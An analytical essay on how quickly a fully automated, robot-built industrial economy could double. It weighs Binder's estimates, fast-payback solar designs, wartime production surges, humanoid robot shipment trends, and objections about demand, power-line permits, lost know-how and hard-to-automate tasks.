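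Two problems from earlier sections would lower this estimate. Binder still uses net capital values, and valuing everything as if it were new would reduce the range to roughly 0.8 to 1.6 a year. The assumed construction speeds also imply an average delay of less than three months. If new capital instead took nine months to become productive, as at Tesla's Megapack plant in Shanghai, the two corrections together would give roughly 0.6 to 1.0 a year. Industry would then double every 8 to 14 months, so redesigned plants might do little more than offset optimistic assumptions elsewhere in the estimate.

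### Solar power that doubles in weeks

For this range, Binder also assumes that fossil fuels remain available, because present solar panels would keep growth below 0.64 a year. In the fourth part of the series, Binder therefore asks how little material and energy a solar power system could need. From here on, Binder relies on the properties of materials, laboratory results and engineering estimates rather than evidence from existing factories.

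A solar panel's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. For today's silicon panels, this is about a year. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. Binder designs every component for one year of service.

The resulting panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. It contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light well. Machines would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. It delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 1.2 days.

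The rest of the system takes much more energy to build than the film. With cables, voltage converters, a 1,000 km power line and batteries for the night included, the time the system needs to generate the energy used to build it rises to 10.4 days. The wiring and converters account for nearly two-thirds of that time. If energy were the only limit on growth, the system could double in about a week.

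The factories that make the film, wire and batteries also take energy to build, and fast growth leaves little time to recover it. Aluminium shows how this works. Making the system's aluminium accounts for 3.0 days of the payback time. A smelting cell must run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. In an economy growing at a rate g per day, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g days old. Spreading the cell's energy over that time adds 3.0 × 16 × g days to the payback time. Adding up all the processes gives

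g = 1/(10.4 + 154g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

Several assumptions behind this result go well beyond current practice:

- Manufacturers would have to mass-produce panels with two perovskite layers at about 25% efficiency. The laboratory record for such cells is 28%, but nobody makes them at large scale.
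- The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting the iron rust again. Their catalyst must last a year, while tests so far have lasted hundreds of hours.
- Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones, such as smelters, up to five. Claude estimated these times and the weight of each plant.
- Robots would do all the work, and materials would move between plants without delay.

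The result does not depend much on the last assumption. Even with twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, all the versions Binder considers double in ten days to a month. If the plants making the system needed as much capital as today's, it would still double in about 32 days, so most of the improvement over present solar power comes from the lightweight, short-lived design.

The design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's current power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks a different design could do without caesium.

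A working design would not necessarily let industry double in weeks. In Binder's model, even if energy were free, other capital goods would limit growth to a rate of about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Binder thinks mining and smelting could also become much faster. Vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder finds it harder to estimate from physical principles alone how quickly they could reproduce.

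### Are factory-based estimates far too slow?

Some critics think that all these figures greatly underestimate what a superintelligent AI could design. Forethought expects the doubling time to fall far below its initial estimate of about a year, and uses living things as a guide to how fast machines might eventually reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, while fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable limit for robots.

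One reader called the note "systematically too slow" and objected to treating evolution's results as a limit. The reader saw no more reason to think a fruit fly is the fastest possible replicator than to think a cheetah is the fastest possible vehicle. Davidson accepted that the note was wrong to call the fly's speed an upper bound. But he argued that it isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because a useful replicator must also make the machines that make everything else, which a fly can't do.

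Animals also have an advantage over factories because their food already contains many of the complex molecules they need. Another reader estimated that growing an organism this way takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making machinery from ore takes about 100. If machines use 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, they would take between four months and three years to use the energy needed to make their own weight in new machines. That broadly agrees with the factory-based estimates, but the reader gave only rough sources for the inputs.

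Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes its own food from sunlight. In one set of measurements it doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days, so physics doesn't require solar-powered reproduction to take a year. But duckweed gets its carbon from the air and its minerals already dissolved in water, and nearly all of its cells absorb light or nutrients. It does not have to smelt rock, generate electricity or build anything rigid.

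A proposal from the same discussion would combine biological growth with industrial work. It would start with 1,000 engineered insects, each weighing a milligram, and their number would double every two days. After 100 days they would weigh a billion tonnes, enough for ten billion 100 kg robots. The insects would then merge into larger "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis, which would build ordinary factories.

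The arithmetic is correct, but growing the insects is the easy part. Rice farming already leaves about a billion tonnes of straw every year, so biological material is not scarce. Davidson pointed out that metamorphosis changes one organism and does not join millions into one, and that larger and more sophisticated organisms reproduce more slowly. It is also unclear how the biorobots would take instructions. The proposer answered that AI could solve such problems in simulation, but critics doubted that simulations could be accurate enough, since some faults in a living system appear only after weeks or months. The proposal therefore depends on a breakthrough in biological design, and the doubling time of fruit flies cannot be used to estimate how long that would take.

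Forethought has another argument for rapid acceleration, based on how costs fall as production grows. Judging by other industries, it expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, about a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. Over that billionfold growth, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days if learning is slow, a few hours if it is moderate, and less than a second if it is fast.

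A doubling time of less than a second is a sign that the trend can't hold over so wide a range. The calculation also starts from the very small number of existing humanoid robots, while the factories and machines needed to make them already exist in enormous numbers. By the note's estimate, world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If industry grew by that much at the middling rate of learning, its doubling time would fall to between two and five weeks, rather than a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

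Other readers expected a superintelligent AI to skip robots and build *nanotechnology*, machines that assemble things on a molecular scale. One thought the AI might need only a laboratory and a few days. Davidson agreed there was some chance of skipping the robot stage, but said that the note assumes AI workers only as capable as top human experts. Binder points out that nanotechnology would still have to store power overnight and move it over long distances, which would keep the doubling time in weeks, but can't rule out several days if tiny machines did everything locally.

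The critics are right that present factories don't limit future designs. But new designs may take a lot of computing and experiments, and as one reader noted, AI can't get much more computing power until industry makes more chips. If so, existing factories would determine the speed of the first few doublings, even if later ones were far faster.

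## Comparing the estimate with real industrial growth

No economy has both run without workers and reinvested everything it made, so nobody can check a doubling time of one to two years directly. Wars provide the closest comparison, because a government at war will pay almost anything for more of a few products. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after six such jumps in demand. The last column converts their yearly growth multiples into doubling times.

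| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |

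In every case except the drones, output doubled within 16 months, about as fast as the estimate for industry as a whole or faster. The drone figures are doubtful. The study labels them as first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by camera, but growth of 32% a year is too slow for these, because the study also says their makers grew from craft workshops to producing more than two million a year. The 32% is close to the study's growth rate for drones of every kind, which is probably what the row describes.

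In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the jump in demand raised the yearly multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar jump in demand for robots would mean doubling every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for mature products such as robot arms. But the range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out synthetic rubber, at 4.65, and drones, at 1.2, so the table supports a much wider range.

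None of the wartime surges lasted long. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 48,000 in 1942, doubling their output every eight months. In 1944 output grew by only 12%, and in 1945 it fell by almost half as the war ended.

### Robot production

Humanoid robot production is growing in peacetime at a pace comparable to that of wartime industry. Research firms disagree about how many robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report with the highest figure, more than 40,000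 from China.

The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference of only about six months of growth at this pace. The firm that counted 22,000 puts growth over the year at close to 300%, which is a doubling time of six months, and Koetsier's 432% implies five months. So the trend that Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025 has continued. Morgan Stanley has raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

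Output grows more slowly for robots that factories already make by the million. Factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and that output doubles every three and a half years. They also made about 16 million drones, and drone output doubles in a little under three years.

If current trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which Denain and Rivière call speculative. In their other scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, and the historical surges would suggest 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of gearboxes, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

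### One product and the whole industrial base

If the forty-machine workshop bought forty machines from its neighbours, it would double in the time it took to deliver them, but the neighbourhood would have no more machines than before. A small industry grows in much the same way, by buying what it needs from the rest of the economy. At $50,000 each, the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 were worth $0.8 billion. Ten more doublings would bring that to about $820 billion, less than 1% of world output of about $110 trillion. Humanoid production could therefore double every six months for five years with little strain on the rest of the economy, except on the few firms that make scarce parts.

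Wartime production also drew on the rest of the economy, since car makers converted existing plants to make tanks and aircraft engines. Total American output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 90% between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of a little over five years. Part of that growth came from employing the millions of people who were out of work in 1939. The stock of machine tools took even longer to double.

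The surges are therefore weak evidence for how fast a whole industrial base can grow, but they are better evidence that organising production lines, training crews and finding suppliers doesn't always take years. If it did, manufacturers couldn't have doubled their output every six to eight months.

Chinese steel is a closer comparison, because power stations, machinery makers and construction firms were expanding alongside it. China's steelmaking capacity grew from about 150 million tonnes a year in 2000 to more than 1.1 billion in 2014, doubling roughly every five years. Output grew fastest in the first decade, from about 130 million tonnes to 640 million, doubling every 4.3 years, a growth rate of 0.16 a year. Electricity generation tripled over the same decade, doubling about every six years.

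Steel thus grew at about a third of the 0.45 a year that Binder estimates for an automated economy with construction lags. But China reinvested only about two-fifths of its output. With a reinvestment share (s) of 0.4, a self-production time (T) of two years and annual depreciation (d) of 5%, the formula s/T − d gives 0.15 a year, close to steel's actual growth rate. The match is partly luck, because much of the investment went into housing and roads, which make no steel, and China imported much of its iron ore. Still, the case shows that heavy industry can grow for a decade at roughly the rate implied by a two-year self-production time and a high reinvestment share.

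China could also staff its new plants, because millions of people were leaving farms for cities. China's steel output has stayed near a billion tonnes a year since about 2019, mainly because its demand for construction steel stopped growing.

### Why rich economies double only over decades

American buildings, equipment and housing are worth about $50 trillion, or about two and a half years of output in 2017. If all output were reinvested and nothing wore out, that ratio would allow a doubling time of 1.7 years, compared with an actual doubling time of about thirty years.

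Most of the difference comes from consumption and wear. Americans put about 13% of output into physical capital, which adds 5.2% to the stock each year. If wear takes away three percentage points, the stock grows by 2.2% a year and doubles in 32 years.

Americans could save more, but without more workers the extra capital would do less and less good. In a standard textbook model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. The ratio of capital to output would rise from two and a half years to four, so each further doubling would be slower and less profitable than the last unless robots were added to the workforce.

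Slow growth in the past therefore doesn't contradict the estimate, but it doesn't support it either. No economy has reinvested nearly everything it produced for long enough to show whether the ratio would stay at two years.

### From today's industries to an economy that builds itself

A newly automated economy could not start at the maximum growth rate, because it would have too many shops and offices and too few machine makers. A simple calculation shows roughly how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output into automated factories, which reinvest everything and grow at a rate g. If capital is worth k years of output, the automated part becomes as large as the existing economy after

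t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

years. With g at 0.56, k at 2.5 and f at 13%, that is 4.4 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, it is 13 years. A 130-fold cut in investment makes the wait only three times longer, because most of the automated sector's capital comes from its own growth.

Binder also modelled the transition in detail, using 71 industries from the American input-output tables. In the model, a planner decides which industries to expand, and no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Households keep consuming what they consume now. Machinery and metals double within months, because their present output is tiny compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity grows slowest, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly power companies, as a rough measure of the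 economy's size.

Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if operating hours stay at present levels, robots and computing cost what is expected, and there are no construction lags. The second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third takes 1.5. By then the economy has nearly the mix of industries that grows fastest, and its doubling time is close to the 1.3 years calculated from the 71-industry tables for steady growth.

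The next table shows the effects of saving and delays if plants run around the clock. Each cell gives the years until energy output doubles and, in brackets, until it quadruples.

| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

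Saving more than about 70% of output makes no difference, because machine makers and builders can't expand any faster. Delays matter more than in steady growth. A six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, partly because the model starts with no new capital under construction.

The published figure of about four years for the first doubling therefore assumes either round-the-clock production or no construction lags. If a six-month lag added the same 1.7 years at present operating hours, energy output would take about six years to double, the same doubling time as in China between 2000 and 2010. The second doubling of robot-built industry would be much quicker, however.

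Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use as factory space. Keeping consumption at today's level would mean investing more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, so people would get no richer even as the economy multiplied. If people consumed half of output instead, the first doubling would take only two or three months longer.

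The model assumes that its planner makes no mistakes and that robots can do every job from the first day. Without these assumptions, the transition would be slower. The model also starts from the economy of 2017, but a real economy would probably have built many more robots, power stations and machine tools before automation was complete, which would speed up the transition.

Robots are not the main obstacle in the model. With round-the-clock production, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which is roughly compatible with the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière find plausible three years after a jump in demand.

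### Tasks that robots cannot do

Many economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit output. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, doing the automated ones a thousand times better adds little, because output still depends on the tasks people do, and people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automation will speed up growth, but that output will be only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration.

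*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this idea. Jones and Tonetti's figures don't refute Binder's, because their model bases the pace of automation on the historical record, while Binder's starts when automation is complete.

How many times a robot-built industry could double depends on how much human work would remain. Binder replied that production could grow twentyfold if people still did one task in twenty, which is 4.3 doublings. If they did one task in a hundred, production could double 6.6 times.

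Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. He debated the question with Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Even if Lee is right, Binder's arithmetic allows four to seven doublings.

But Lee adds that the remaining work would be scattered, which isn't accounted for in the arithmetic. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be at the mine when a machine gets stuck. Technicians who spend most of their time travelling or waiting can't each look after a hundred times as much machinery. Remote control would help when a robot can't judge what to do, but not when its hands can't do the task.

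### Who would want so much output?

The wartime surges ended when demand did, so weak demand is a serious objection. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepted that machines could keep multiplying and that rival powers might want them to, but saw this as a special scenario rather than the normal continuation of economics. Another asked whether consumers could afford the goods, since robots would push down wages while the boom pushed up interest rates and the prices of energy and raw materials.

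Binder expects the early years to look different, with investors competing for machinery and builders, and perhaps more people working in factories than before. Even without an arms race, people could use far more than industry makes today. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Whether people could buy that much would depend on who owned the robots and how governments taxed the owners.

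People might also prefer to consume more and build less. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, at present operating hours, ordinary saving behaviour would cut growth from 0.45 a year to 0.23, lengthening the doubling time from one and a half years to three. Binder thinks competition would push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, it would have less than half the other's production after two years. A government might not care about that gap unless it feared its rival. A reasonable estimate of the doubling time is therefore three years in a peaceful world and one and a half in a hostile one.

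### Regulation and power lines

Governments could also ban or slow the construction of robot-built industry. Binder replies that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and that the profits would tempt some government to allow it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another state, and China might allow them even if the United States did not.

This argument depends on only one country being willing, so it gives more reason to expect fast growth somewhere than in any particular place. That country would also need chips, which no country can currently make alone without heavy losses.

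Ordinary permits may be a bigger obstacle than bans, especially for electricity. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that a new data centre takes 18 to 24 months to design and build, but a high-voltage power line takes seven to ten years or more, including permits, routing, environmental review and lawsuits. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive. In Binder's transition model, energy output quadruples in just over six years at present operating hours and without lags, which is less time than it takes to plan and build a single high-voltage line.

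Factories could avoid some of the wait by building their own power stations or moving to where electricity is already plentiful. China tripled its electricity generation in ten years, so the long delays are not physically necessary. But permits matter even if they delay only the first round, because the first round decides how long the transition takes. A country that kept today's rules for power lines would probably need closer to ten years than four for its first doubling of energy.

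### Lost know-how

Much of what factory workers know has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, restarting the plants could take decades, because thousands of people know which settings a specific machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable, and that more capable systems could learn a new task from textbooks and by trial and error. A third reply is that robots would take over one job at a time, while the people who understood each job were still there to correct them.

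The objection is strongest for the most advanced chips, because few firms have the knowledge to make them and each experiment takes months. For this reason, some readers of Binder's series expected chip production to be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital that industry needs, so builders could start more chip plants early to make up for the long wait. One reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry that much, and thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder's transition model can't resolve this disagreement, because its 71 industry categories group chip plants with the rest of electronics.

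### Will capable robots take 10 to 20 years to spread?

Lee also expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with a person's full physical abilities and having 100 million or a billion affordable ones at work. He points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that were already carrying lunches around an American campus six years earlier. They worked well, and the company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

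This is not much slower than Binder's estimate. Going from 16,000 humanoids to 100 million takes 12.6 doublings, and going to a billion takes 15.9. Over 10 to 20 years, that is a doubling every 7.5 to 19 months, as fast as most of the wartime surges. Lee disagrees mainly about when the growth would start. He thinks today's humanoids lack good enough hands and are too expensive to maintain, so the 10 to 20 years have not begun. Cotra suspects that the robots' main weakness is their software. If so, better AI would make the bodies that factories are already producing more useful.

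Lee's worry about repairs can be checked against Binder's figures. A $30,000 robot that replaces four workers at $70,000 a year saves about $770 a day, so if nobody could repair it, it would have to last 39 days to pay for itself. A robot that lasted only a week would lose money. If it broke down every week but needed only a $500 motor each time, the parts would cost $26,000 a year, which is affordable as long as the repairs are quick. Robots therefore have to become somewhat more durable, but they need not last as long as people do.

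Binder accepts that adopting the technology will take time, but considers a few years unimportant when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether the growth will ever happen, but a ten-year delay matters a great deal to a government deciding how soon to prepare.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, and by most counts shipments have since risen at least fourfold in a year. His other signs were lower costs and easier repairs, and shipments alone don't show either. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, although the Chinese report that counted 40,000 describes the robots as already in routine use.

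### Possible or likely?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation relies on input-output tables, which record how much steel and machinery each industry needs but not whether engineers will build a robot that can do a machinist's job, whether its owners will want more factories, or whether a government will let them build.

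Binder argues that rivalry between countries and companies makes the explosion likely once the technology exists. There is some historical support for this, since governments at war have repeatedly redirected whole industries within a year or two. But in peacetime, even industries that could expand very quickly, such as Fanuc's robot factories, have grown only as fast as their orders.
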